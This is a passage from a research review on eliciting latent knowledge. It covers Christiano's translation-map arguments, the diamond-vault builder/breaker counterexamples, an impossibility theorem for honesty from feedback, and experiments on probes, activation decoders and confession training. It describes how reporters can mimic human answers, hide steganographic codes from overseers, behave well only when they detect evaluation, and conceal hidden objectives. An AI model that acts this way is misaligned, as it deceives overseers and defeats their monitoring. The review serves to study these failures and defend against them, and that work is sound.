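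Both models have to specify the system's world model and the meaning of questions. The difference is in what they add:

- The honest model adds *c*, then fills in the people on condition that their answers agree with the honest ones.
- The bad model adds the person's world model and fills in the people on condition that their answers agree with HumanAnswer.

The agreement condition gives honesty no advantage, because it can help specify either model. HumanAnswer also agrees with people on the questions they answer correctly. The bad model may become even easier to specify, since the person's world model and the system's are supposed to describe the same world. A condition could require the two world models to give roughly the same probabilities to the videos in the training set, which would rule out most candidates for the person's model.

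So we compare the length of *c* with the length of the person's world model after these discounts. If, for illustration, *c* is 50,000 bits and the person's model is 30,000, honesty takes 20,000 more bits.

Christiano gave a reason to expect a gap in this direction. Once the system's world model is in place, choosing *c* mostly determines the person's world model, so one can specify the person's model either directly or by choosing *c*. People may learn about the world by looking for simple models that predict what they see. If so, a simplicity prior is close to the best possible way to specify the model they end up with. There is no particular reason to expect a randomly chosen map to be as good.

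He was not very confident in this argument and said it needed specific examples. He also thought savings elsewhere might offset *c*. Developers could specify the map first, then the person's world model on condition that it matched the map's output. Each bit used to specify the map would then save a bit in specifying the person's model. This is the same idea as in the two-head proposal, and it also depends on the bit counts happening to work out.

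### Trying to make the honest map cheaper

Developers could favour continuous maps, which take similar situations to similar situations. A hack that perfectly fakes a cat on camera is similar to a slightly worse one that leaves a visible seam, and the intended map keeps them similar. The indirect map *c*\* doesn't, because it turns the perfect hack into a real cat and the slightly worse one into a hacked camera.

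This requires knowing which of the system's internal states are similar. Counting how many bits differ is one possible measure, but it relies on assumptions that seemed very brittle to Christiano. If a system stores room numbers in binary, changing one bit can change the cat's recorded location from room 1 (0001) to room 9 (1001). The turned-camera test needs no measure of similarity, but Christiano couldn't make that work either.

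A system that computes HumanAnswer has to model how people gather evidence, so making that process complicated enough could make HumanAnswer longer than the honest answer. Christiano thought the most realistic way to do this was to have AI helpers design more and more ingenious sensors.

He saw several problems with this. If the helpers build sensors from tiny machines that people don't understand, people have to ask the helpers what the readings mean, so the method depends on the honest answers it is meant to provide. The sensors may also stop getting more complex in any way that matters. If even a very capable helper can only build smaller cameras, a predictor needs only a limit on what the cameras can see, which could be much shorter than *c*. A predictor could also avoid modelling the helpers in detail by computing what it would do in their place.

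Christiano guessed that this approach would either work completely, because nobody could fool the sensors, or give honesty only a modest, fixed advantage. He also found it strange to build physical instruments to discover something the system already knows.

Since *c* produces descriptions in human terms, developers might be able to write at least part of it in a form people can inspect. People could then judge whether a proposed translation was plausible, instead of relying on a network's bias toward short programs to choose one.

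Changing the order of specification might also help. *c*\* uses the person's expectations and both models' accounts of what a camera would show. If developers had to specify the map before any of these were available, *c*\* could not reuse them, and the intended map might be simpler. Another idea is to treat both world models as descriptions of one unobserved reality, and to translate through that reality instead of through the video. Christiano found all of these ideas vaguely plausible but could not turn any of them into an algorithm.

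**Rewarding precise answers.** HumanAnswer tends to be vaguer than the honest answer. If the system knows that the cat is behind the sofa but the camera shows only the sofa, HumanAnswer spreads its probability over the whole room. Christiano noted that a penalty for uncertainty could easily make the honest answer score better, but a third system would beat both. It outputs whatever probabilities it expects to earn the highest score from the person grading them, and it is about as simple as HumanAnswer.

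### An attempt in the Game of Life

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a week's work with Christiano on a simpler version of the mismatch. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. Fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours' states. Simple patterns can move across the grid, and complicated ones can carry out computations.

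In this example, the full grid is the real world. A person looks at a section 10^10 cells wide and 10^10 cells high, but sees only the number of live cells in each block of 10^7 by 10^7. This gives an image of 1,000 by 1,000 blocks, about the resolution of a camera, and a new frame arrives every 10^8 steps. The person explains what they see with three kinds of things:

- still life, which doesn't change
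- soup, which changes unpredictably and may grow, shrink, settle down or disappear
- gliders, which are small patterns that move diagonally and turn still life into soup when they hit it

The training questions include whether an area will be soup or still life in 100 frames. People answer them with hindsight, so their answers are more accurate than any prediction they could have made from the earlier frames. To match these answers, a system has to learn the real rules of the grid and then describe the results in terms of soup and gliders.

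The equivalent of the hacked camera is a soup that keeps the number of live cells in each block constant. It looks exactly like still life to the person, so HumanAnswer is "still life", while the honest answer is "soup".

The write-up connects this to the goal of keeping people safe while they think. In its example, a glider protected by thick walls of still life crosses an area to test whether anything is there. An adversary turns part of a wall into self-regulating soup, gets through and changes the glider's course. Anyone who relies on HumanAnswer still believes that the walls are intact and the result is reliable.

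Developers could try to learn the honest map by requiring it to respect the passage of time. Let *s*′ be the state of the grid, *F*′ the real rules and *F* the person's rough rules. Translating a state and then predicting should give the same result as predicting and then translating:

$$F(c(s'))=c(F'(s'))$$

This avoids the main difficulty with the turned camera. Developers don't have to find a matching change inside the system, because both models already have a rule for moving forward in time.

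Bad maps also pass this test. A map that translates every state into an empty grid passes perfectly, because an empty grid stays empty. The labelled answers would presumably rule out that map, but a more elaborate one can exploit the same weakness. The person's rules are precise about some things, such as gliders, and vague about others, such as soup. If training penalises uncertain predictions, it favours maps that describe everything in terms of what the rules are precise about. In the extreme case, the map could describe a computer, built from gliders and the like, that simulates the real grid. Its predictions would be excellent even though its descriptions had nothing to do with what was really there.

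The correct map can do badly on the test. Some real patterns emit gliders continually, but the person's model doesn't include such patterns, so in it they count as soup. If one is about to emit a billion gliders, the correct translation is that a billion gliders will come out of some soup, which is almost impossible under the person's rules. A test that penalises surprise would therefore penalise an honest account of anything people don't yet understand.

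The write-up is labeled incomplete, and the later report by Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge made it obsolete. Failing to find a solution in a week is weak evidence that none exists. However, the example was meant to be easier than reality, since the person and the camera are outside the grid and nothing in it can tamper with them directly.

### A tie is the best outcome

Even if someone repaired all of these problems, requiring agreement could at best offset the extra bits that honesty requires, as Christiano had concluded from his bit counts. It can't make a system more likely to answer questions with the honest output than with the predicted human answer, because agreement is symmetrical. Swapping the two outputs changes neither the condition nor the number of bits.

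Any preference for honesty has to come from somewhere else, which in Christiano's proposal is the more careful set of labels. The 1,000-bit lead in his figures exists only if agreement already accounts for nearly all the bits needed to specify the honest translation. A 6,000-bit overlap with a consistency check would be six times that lead and would eliminate it.

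## Whether feedback on answers can guarantee honesty

After the two-head proposal, Christiano and colleagues asked whether any training strategy could make a system report what it knows, however it represents the world. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is information that a system uses but people can't see in its outputs. Christiano and colleagues doubted that feedback on answers could be enough, because many different systems can earn the same feedback.

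### The diamond in the vault

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people. People can't follow a complicated sequence of actions, but they can see whether the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal.

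A plan that hacks the camera or swaps the diamond for a fake can produce an equally good video. To predict that video, the predictor must represent the hack or the swap, so the information exists inside the AI. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's work to answer questions. If the reporter's answer is that the diamond is no longer on the pedestal, people can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

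The simplest way to train the reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can tell what happened, including any clumsy attempt to hack the camera. Developers reward the reporter for matching people's answers, then use it to answer questions about a stronger AI's plans. As with the questions about Alice, a reporter that meets either target gets a perfect score in this training.

Christiano and colleagues used a game to test ideas for improving on this. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. A single such world defeats the strategy, even if that world is unlikely. These counterexamples show that a strategy can't guarantee honesty, but they don't show that it would usually fail. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some strategy could solve the problem even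 in the worst case.

### Better labels

Developers could get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers do. For example, a person could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that gives the answer it predicts from the viewer will say that the diamond is safe, and it will be penalised because its answer doesn't match the operator's label.

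However, a reporter could check all 100 weaknesses by reasoning with the human world model better than any viewer would. This reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the honest reporter does, but it would miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI helpers could teach people about transistors, so that people could stage and label such attacks too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the helpers are safe and do their best. But the predictor learned by gradient descent, while people learn through arguments and experiments that they can follow, so teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training it did. If developers don't have that much computing power, a reporter can match every label by predicting what the best-informed people they can train would answer, and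 its answers will miss whatever those people don't know.

Developers might also search directly for the world model that would best help people predict videos. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people who adopted it would not know how to answer questions about diamonds.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest that received 197 proposals. Some contestants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping the system would extrapolate from them to truthful answers. But if the labels come from evaluators 1 to 10, the system might learn to predict evaluator 12, who still misses some hacks. Developers could tag each label with its evaluator's number and then ask for evaluator 1,000. But a system that models how the labels were produced may then give the answer that fits the likeliest explanation for that tag, such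 as a typing error.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes something similar for language models. It trains a model on different levels of oversight, then asks for the judgement of an "ideal" evaluator. The paper argues that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably, so this request might bring that knowledge out. This could work well in practice, but the counterexample still applies in principle. No label came from an ideal evaluator, so the model could interpret "ideal" as the best evaluator in its data.

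Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across situations. If two hacks are nearly identical and the reporter mentions only the one that leaves a visible trace, it is probably predicting what people would notice. But a reporter can learn to give answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They were less sure that cheating would be easy, and thought there might well be a check that makes it harder than answering honestly.

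### Answers that vary with the hidden facts

One idea mentioned earlier is to reward more varied answers. Suppose 1,000 videos all show the diamond on its pedestal, but an intruder has faked 50 of them. People know how common fakes are but can't tell which videos are fake. The human-answer predictor answers "safe" every time, while the honest reporter answers "stolen" for the 50 fakes, so a reward for variation favours the honest reporter.

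Checking how often a reporter says "stolen" does not favour an honest reporter over one that answers partly at random. The random one can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a simulated dice roll, and say "stolen" 5% of the time. Over 1,000 videos it will say "stolen" about 50 times, as the honest reporter does, but only two or three of those 50 videos will be fakes. Testing whether the answers change with the predictor's state doesn't expose this reporter either, because a different state gives a different roll.

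The training labels don't expose this reporter. It picks at random from the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, and developers train only on videos that leave people confident of the answer. On those videos, almost every situation it could pick gives the same answer. If predicting people is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state honestly, this reporter is still simpler and faster than an honest one, because the random choice adds little complexity or computation.

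### Searching the reporter for a model of people

A reporter that predicts human answers has to do much of the same reasoning as a person, so developers could look inside it for a model of people. They could train another network on the reporter's internal activity and see how easily it learns to predict human behaviour. They could also measure how much they have to change the reporter before it predicts people well. They could then penalise the reporter if the other network learns easily or if the reporter needs little change.

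This works only if "predicting human behaviour" means something different from "reporting well". People answer the training questions correctly, so an honest reporter predicts their answers perfectly. A penalty for predicting those answers would therefore fall on an honest reporter as well as on one that says what a human would answer. The Alignment Research Center suggested testing whether the reporter works out people's answers to questions they are unsure about, which developers leave out of the training data, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty. An honest reporter doesn't need to work out either.

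The counterexample is a reporter that contains a scrambled model of people. Cryptographers study ways to obfuscate a program by rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but its code is hard to use for anything else. If unscrambling the reporter is harder than learning to predict people from scratch, access to it won't help the other network, and the test won't detect the model. The reporter can still be simpler than an honest one if the honest translation is long enough.

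Nobody has shown that gradient descent would produce a scrambled model of people. However, the penalty would favour one over an unscrambled model, and a builder who wants a guarantee has to rule it out.

### Making the predictor rely on the answers

Honest answers contain useful information about the world, so developers could train another AI to perform a task using the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when that AI does well. In one prizewinning version, a network has to predict the second half of a video using only what it can learn by questioning the reporter. If the reporter leaves out a hack because people wouldn't notice it, the prediction should be worse.

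Answers can carry information that has nothing to do with their meaning. The reporter and the other AI could develop a code in which "the diamond is safe" means one thing and "the diamond is secure" means another. Hiding information this way is called steganography. Developers could prevent this particular code by allowing only "yes" and "no" as answers.

Even then, the reward could favour a code over honesty, because a code can carry more information. Suppose the developers ask 30 yes-or-no questions that nobody can check, and the honest answer to each is "no" 95% of the time. If the answers are independent, honest ones carry about 0.29 bits each, or about 9 bits in total. A code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often carries 30 bits, enough to pick out one of about a billion states of the vault.

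Developers could require the answers to be consistent with each other, which makes it harder for the reporter to hide a code in them. But some facts hardly constrain any others, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could easily remove questions about the moon, but when people suspect a hack, many relevant facts are just as unconstrained, including whether the hack happened, so the reporter could use that answer as part of its code. The Alignment Research Center was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently. It gave prizes to proposals that only this more elaborate code could defeat, because the counterexample needed an extra pessimistic assumption.

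Another version gives the predictor a helper that reasons with the human world model. The predictor describes the situation in human terms, the helper works out what follows, and the predictor uses the result. An honest description would let the predictor hand over some of its work, but so would a made-up one. For example, the predictor could describe a computer in the corner of the vault that runs a calculation the predictor needs, and say that the output determines what happens next. The helper would have to do the calculation to work out what follows, even though the vault contains no such computer.

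### The problem as a causal diagram

Each of these counterexamples defeats one proposal, and someone could always suggest another proposal. Friedl and colleagues instead proved a result about training on behaviour in general. They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first. A diagram for the vault might contain the following variables.

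| Variable | Type | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *Y*: whether the diamond is in the vault | Chance | Nothing |
| *H*: whether someone has hacked the camera | Chance | Nothing |
| *V*: the video | Chance | *Y*, *H* |
| *X*: the information available to the AI | Chance | *Y*, *H*, *V* |
| *Q*: the question | Chance | Nothing |
| *D*: the answer | Decision | *Q*, *X* |
| *E*: the answer the evaluator thinks is correct | Chance | *Q*, *V* |
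| *U*: the reward | Utility | *D*, *E* |

The diagram specifies the probability of each value of a chance variable, given the variables it depends on. A decision variable has no such probabilities until the agent supplies a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it observes. The utility variable gives the score that an optimal policy maximises on average.

*Y* and *H* are latent, meaning the developers can't observe them, so the reward can't depend on them directly. The developers can instead use the evaluator's judgement, which depends only on the question and the video.

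The probabilities can change from one setting to another. For example, intruders might hack one camera in a thousand during training and half of all cameras later. Friedl and colleagues call each set of probabilities a distribution, and they define an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every distribution. A training strategy consists of a reward based on observable variables, a method of collecting data and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. To solve ELK, the strategy must produce a capable agent that answers honestly, including about latent variables.

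One diagram represents the real world and another represents the agent's beliefs. An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if no other answer is more probable according to those beliefs, given what the agent observes:

$$P_{\text{beliefs}}(Y=y \mid \text{observations}) \ge P_{\text{beliefs}}(Y=\hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Honesty therefore means giving one's best guess, which can produce odd results. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, a 35% chance that it is in a robber's bag and a 25% chance that it is abroad. If asked where the diamond is, the agent would honestly answer "in the vault", but if asked whether the diamond is in the vault, it would honestly answer "no", because it thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is somewhere else. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that questions asking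 for probabilities would need a different definition. They chose best guesses partly because language models usually assert facts instead of listing probabilities.

They also assume that both diagrams contain the same variables and that everyone agrees which variable a question refers to. These assumptions exclude world-model mismatch, so the problem they analyse should be easier than the one Christiano faced with his translation map.

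### When correct feedback favours honesty

Developers usually can't read an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers when they know the truth. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, and the referee later earns a reward for each decision that a perfect video review confirms. The referee earns the most by always following the linesmen, because their call is always the best guess. The reward therefore favours honesty, even though one decision in a hundred is wrong.

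An honest answer can also be false because the person giving it has a wrong model of the world. A referee who mistakenly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes may ignore a correct call. The referee's decision is honest but wrong, and better information from the linesmen wouldn't help.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. They measure capability by regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets on average than the best possible policy would. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent with low regret across a wide range of distributions must have an accurate causal model of its environment.

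If the regret is at most δ, the agent's probability for an answer is off by at most *K*δ, where *K* is a constant that depends on the environment. Because the information determines the answer, the true answer's real probability is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − *K*δ. Once *K*δ is below a half, the true answer is the agent's best guess. If *K* were 20, for example, any regret below 0.025 would be enough.

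This condition is hard to meet. In the flickering camera example, the system's information left about a 1 in 20 chance that there was a cat, so the theorem would not apply. Rewarding true answers would still favour the system's best guess, though.

The theorem also assumes that an answer affects the reward directly, not by changing something else in the world. This assumption is reasonable when a reporter answers questions about old footage, but it fails if developers reward the reporter for how well the vault performs after people act on its answers.

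Feedback can still favor true answers when the evaluator makes random mistakes. If a tenth of the verdicts on yes-or-no questions are wrong at random, a true answer is rewarded 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Predictable mistakes are worse because the agent can get more reward by copying them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal on the training distributions is dishonest.

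The theorem counts an agent as optimal only if it earns the maximum reward. If the evaluator makes a predictable mistake on one question in 10,000, an honest agent earns 99.99% of the maximum and is not optimal. Real training often stops short of the maximum, so it might still produce the honest agent. The proof also shows only that an optimal agent is dishonest on the training questions where it copies the evaluator's mistakes. The agent could in principle answer honestly everywhere else, although always predicting the evaluator may be a simpler rule.

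### Perfect feedback and the wrong goal

The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, which are simple enough that every label is right. Later, someone submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. An AI that learned to judge code says the code is incorrect, while one that learned to predict the engineer's labels says it is correct.

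This is an example of goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it is optimal for the intended reward during training, but in new situations competently maximises a different reward and does very badly by the intended one. An AI that became confused by the new code would not count, because it would no longer be competent at anything. The risk arises when two rewards have the same optimal policies on every training distribution.

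The impossibility theorem has three conditions:

- Developers reward answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on at least one other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are optimal on the training distributions. In other words, as far as the developers know, it might output any of them.

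Under these conditions, training may output an agent that predicts the evaluator instead of an honest one. Let *y*\* be the best guess about the truth, given the agent's information, and *y*ᴱ the best guess about the evaluator's verdict. The proof has four steps:

1. Define one reward that pays 1 for answering *y*\* and another that pays 1 for matching the evaluator. On the training distributions, *y*\* and *y*ᴱ are always the same, so both rewards have the same optimal policies.
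2. Consider an agent that understands the world correctly and maximises the second reward on every distribution. It is also optimal for the first reward during training, so its score is perfect.
3. Because the training strategy is indifferent, it may output this agent.
4. On some other distribution, there is a question for which *y*\* and *y*ᴱ differ. The agent answers *y*ᴱ although it considers *y*\* more probable, so it is dishonest.

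In the code example, the fourth step is the submission with the subtle bug. The agent considers the code incorrect but predicts that the engineer will call it correct, and gives the engineer's answer.

The argument assumes only that there is a distribution outside training on which the evaluator would make a mistake that the agent can predict. It doesn't depend on the evaluator being human or the agent having a short description.

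### What indifference assumes

The claim that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty depends heavily on the condition of indifference, which is that training might output any agent with a perfect score. If one of those agents is dishonest, training might output it. The harder part of the argument is to define honesty precisely and show that a dishonest agent with a perfect score exists whenever the evaluator's judgement can fail outside training.

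A strategy can use only answers as feedback without being indifferent between the honest reporter and the human-answer predictor. Two learning algorithms given the same answers may favour different agents because their priors differ. If the prior favours the honest reporter by 8 to 1, the chance of getting the human-answer predictor instead is 1 in 9. If the honest reporter is 1,000 bits shorter, the chance is about 1 in 10^301. Honesty is not certain in either case, by the theorem, but a developer should worry only about the first because the risk in the second is so small.

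The theorem therefore still allows developers to argue that honesty is very likely, if they have some reason to believe it. The two-head proposal was an attempt to provide such a reason, but it relied on description lengths that nobody has measured. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest suggested another approach, training a series of reporters for increasingly complex predictors. Honest translation may be the simplest option for the earliest predictor. If each later predictor differs only slightly from the one before, updating an honest reporter may be easier than replacing it with a model of people. Many machine-learning researchers similarly think that systems trained to be honest early on will tend to stay honest.

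The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of representing the world. At first, the new method might contribute only 1% of each prediction, so the predictor's outputs change gradually. But the reporter needs a whole new translation as soon as the method appears. If a model of people is shorter than this translation, the reporter may add that instead and give dishonest answers whenever the predictor relies on the new method. How often this would happen depends on how real networks develop, which the theorem does not cover.

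### High probability instead of certainty

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues shows what a weaker guarantee could look like. Its safety bound relies on assumptions about initialisation and training of the kind that the impossibility theorem does not rule out. The paper appeared in July, a month after the theorem, and Ward worked on both papers, but it is not framed as a reply.

Bengio and colleagues also train their Predictor to match ideal probabilities instead of rewarding it for an evaluator's approval. These probabilities are defined even for questions that nobody has labelled, so a Predictor that fails on a new question hasn't yet reached its target. In the impossibility theorem, by contrast, an agent can reach its training target perfectly and still fail on new questions. The change helps only if training can get close to the target on questions that matter and the ideal probabilities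 themselves reveal the danger.

Testing a finished system is limited in a similar way to training one. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats an evaluation as a finite set of interactions and asks which hypotheses about a system the results can separate. Systems can respond to signs that someone is evaluating them, such as the style of the prompts. A system that behaves well only when it detects such signs can produce the same results as one that always behaves well. Passing the test therefore shows that a system behaves well under that test, but not whether it would behave well when it detects no such signs. To show that a system like this can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to comply when the signs were explicit and behave differently when they were not.

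Tests are still useful despite these results. If a reporter answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, developers can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. That figure applies only to questions of the same kind, asked under the same conditions, whose answers someone can check. It doesn't cover the hacked camera if nobody could have included that case in the test.

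Developers could also try to remove the theorem's other conditions. If the training distributions covered every situation where people would use the system, and the evaluator were right in all of them, an optimal agent could not misgeneralise. More cameras and better-informed evaluators would bring developers closer to this. Christiano and colleagues thought these precautions sensible but did not want to depend on them. People might have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI, which would keep searching for ways around the sensors.

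### Using information from inside the system

The theorem also doesn't cover training strategies that use an agent's internal workings. Christiano and colleagues had concluded that information beyond behaviour "seems necessary", since many reporters can score well in training and some will behave badly elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback during training through interpretability methods, which try to determine what the parts of a network represent.

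Access to a network's internal workings does not guarantee honesty either. One proposal from Christiano and colleagues relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor should calculate that a robber has taken the diamond before it calculates all of what the camera will show afterwards. An honest reporter can therefore stop reading the calculations once they establish whether the theft happened. A reporter that predicts what a human would answer also needs the calculations for the rest of the video, because later footage might reveal the theft. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the calculation.

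The penalty can favour the wrong reporter when the robber is careful. Suppose the robber first hacks the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the hack, the predictor hasn't yet worked out whether the theft will happen, but it has worked out that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds either the truth or what people will believe can then answer "safe", while an honest reporter has to keep reading. If this shortcut also saves work on the training videos, where people's beliefs are correct, the penalty will favour the reporter that uses it.

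## What experiments on language models show

Training on answers can't guarantee honesty, but it might still produce honest systems most of the time. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does, but many are uninformative because a system that predicts human answers and one that honestly reports its beliefs would both score well. Suppose the labellers are wrong about 50 of a test's 1,000 questions. A perfect predictor of their answers gives the true answer 95% of the time, and an honest reporter whose beliefs are right 96% of the time scores 96%. On the 50 questions the labellers get wrong, the predictor gets none right and the honest reporter gets about 48.

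To test whether a model says what it believes or what a human would answer, an experiment needs questions the labeller gets wrong in a way the model can predict. If the labeller's mistakes are random, the best prediction of their answer is still the correct one. The model also has to know the correct answer, since an honest model that shares the labeller's mistake will repeat it. And the developers must not train it on correct answers to the test questions, because a model that only predicts labels would then get them right too.

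To show that a model knows its answer is false, researchers can ask it the same question in a setting that gives it no reason to lie. In the MASK benchmark, as the AI company Anthropic describes it, researchers first ask neutrally, then apply pressure and see whether the model contradicts itself. Researchers can also show that the model uses the information for another task, as the vault AI uses its knowledge of a hack to predict the video.

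Researchers can score a test only if they know the answers themselves, so a model that predicts what the researchers would say passes as easily as one that says what it believes. An experiment can provide evidence that a model isn't predicting what a mistaken labeller would say, but it can't as easily show that the model isn't predicting what someone better informed would say.

### Questions about French from people who speak none

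Christiano proposed experiments of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). In his example, a model has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. It already uses tone to predict the next word, so it has some information about tone. People who speak no French want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. With a textbook and a dictionary, they can check its answers about grammar and the literal meanings of words, but not its answers about tone. They train it on questions about grammar and literal meaning and then ask it about tone, and bilingual speakers grade its answers.

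Predicting a human's answer and stating the model's own belief would produce different outputs for only some sentences. For example, "C'est du propre!" literally means something like "that's clean", but French speakers say it about a mess. Someone translating it word for word with a dictionary might say the speaker is pleased. A model that predicts this person's answer would output "pleased", while an honest model that knows the idiom would output "annoyed".

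Christiano guessed that training on two categories wouldn't be enough, and suggested rewarding plausible answers in the third. For example, English speakers can't tell whether an answer about tone is right, but they can reject one that only defines a word. If the checks were strict enough, only models that tell the truth or make things up very convincingly would pass, and he hoped telling the truth would be easier to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, another researcher put the chance of a negative result at over 80%, partly because rewarding plausible answers has often produced answers that are plausible but wrong.

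He deliberately used three categories instead of a thousand. Developers will face only a few big jumps, from questions people answer quickly to ones that need careful thought, then to ones that need very thorough analysis, and finally to ones people never get right.

A successful result could still be misleading, because ordinary text contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing false ones. The model might do well for a reason that doesn't apply to subjects no human understands. Christiano thought a better test would be a model that plays StarCraft and explains its games, if its training text never mentioned StarCraft. A commenter pointed out that training on correct answers also teaches the model about the subject. If a model trained this way is wrong 10% of the time and one trained only for plausibility is wrong 17% of the time, the difference could be due to knowledge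 or honesty.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, needed a predictable labeller, so they invented one. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice (not the Alice who is being blackmailed) and to make a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. For example, Bob accepts an addition only when the first digit of the result is one too high, and he decides whether one sentence contradicts another only by looking for words such as "not" and "never".

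They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In the most demanding test, they trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The score was the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. Without the jump in difficulty, the share recovered was 89%.

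The probes faced the same ambiguity as a system that learns from human answers. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned to detect the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output and repeated Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer. This fits the earlier suggestion that an honest reporter can stop reading a network's calculations sooner than one that predicts what people will say. But they chose this rule partly because they had already seen middle layers transfer better in this experiment.

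Another explanation is that the model has to find the truth in order to make the mistake. To know that a first digit is one too high, it needs the correct sum, and a probe might pick up that intermediate step. This can't fully explain the results, because Bob's rule about "not" and "never" doesn't require understanding the sentences, and the best method recovered 86% of the gap there, compared with 81% for addition. It recovered only 40% on a set of science questions. The average recovery across methods also fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts for one model came in many styles instead of one.

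These results support the premise behind the honest reporter, that a network can contain the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. They are less encouraging about training on answers, because the models learned to repeat Bob's mistakes and the researchers had to examine the models' internals to get the right answers.

### Asking a second model what the first one knows

A probe answers one fixed question. Researchers have since trained decoders, which are language models that take another model's activations and any question about them as input, and answer in words. Decoders are the closest existing systems to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted to attach to the vault AI.

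Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations, using about a million examples. Some questions were about the instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and others were about the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The training data included no activations from models fine-tuned to hide something.

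The tests came from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to use information that they deny having. One family of models hints at a secret word without ever saying it. Another adapts its replies to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A third follows encoded instructions. Somebody who sees only the model's denial would conclude that there is no secret, so a decoder that predicts this person's answer should fail to reveal it.

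The decoder found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. But simpler methods remain competitive. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results by writing the start of a text, such as "The secret is", and letting the model continue it. Karvonen and colleagues matched or beat the best methods that don't look inside the model on two of the three tasks.

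A decoder can succeed without reading any beliefs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a decoder can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations, then answer from that text. This might explain some of the success with encoded instructions, since the code is in the prompt and a capable decoder could decipher it. It doesn't explain success with the secret word as well, because the word isn't in the prompts or replies. Decoders are also often vague and sometimes make things up, according to the same paper, so their answers should be checked another way.

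The secret-word result only weakly supports the honest target, because the decoder was wrong four times out of five. Its training labels were also as correct as possible. These tests have not yet shown what a decoder learns when the people who label its examples share a mistake that the activations reveal.

### Training a model to confess

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make the model itself more forthcoming by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In each conversation, a follow-up question checks whether the previous answer was true, and the model learns to admit when it was not.

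They then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights or secretly sharing the user's location, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The original model always denied having one. After training, the model's F1 score for admitting the objective, which penalises both missed objectives and false confessions, was 0.98 out of 1. False confessions occurred in at most 1% of cases, so it hadn't learned to confess to everything. Interrogation recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the objectives.

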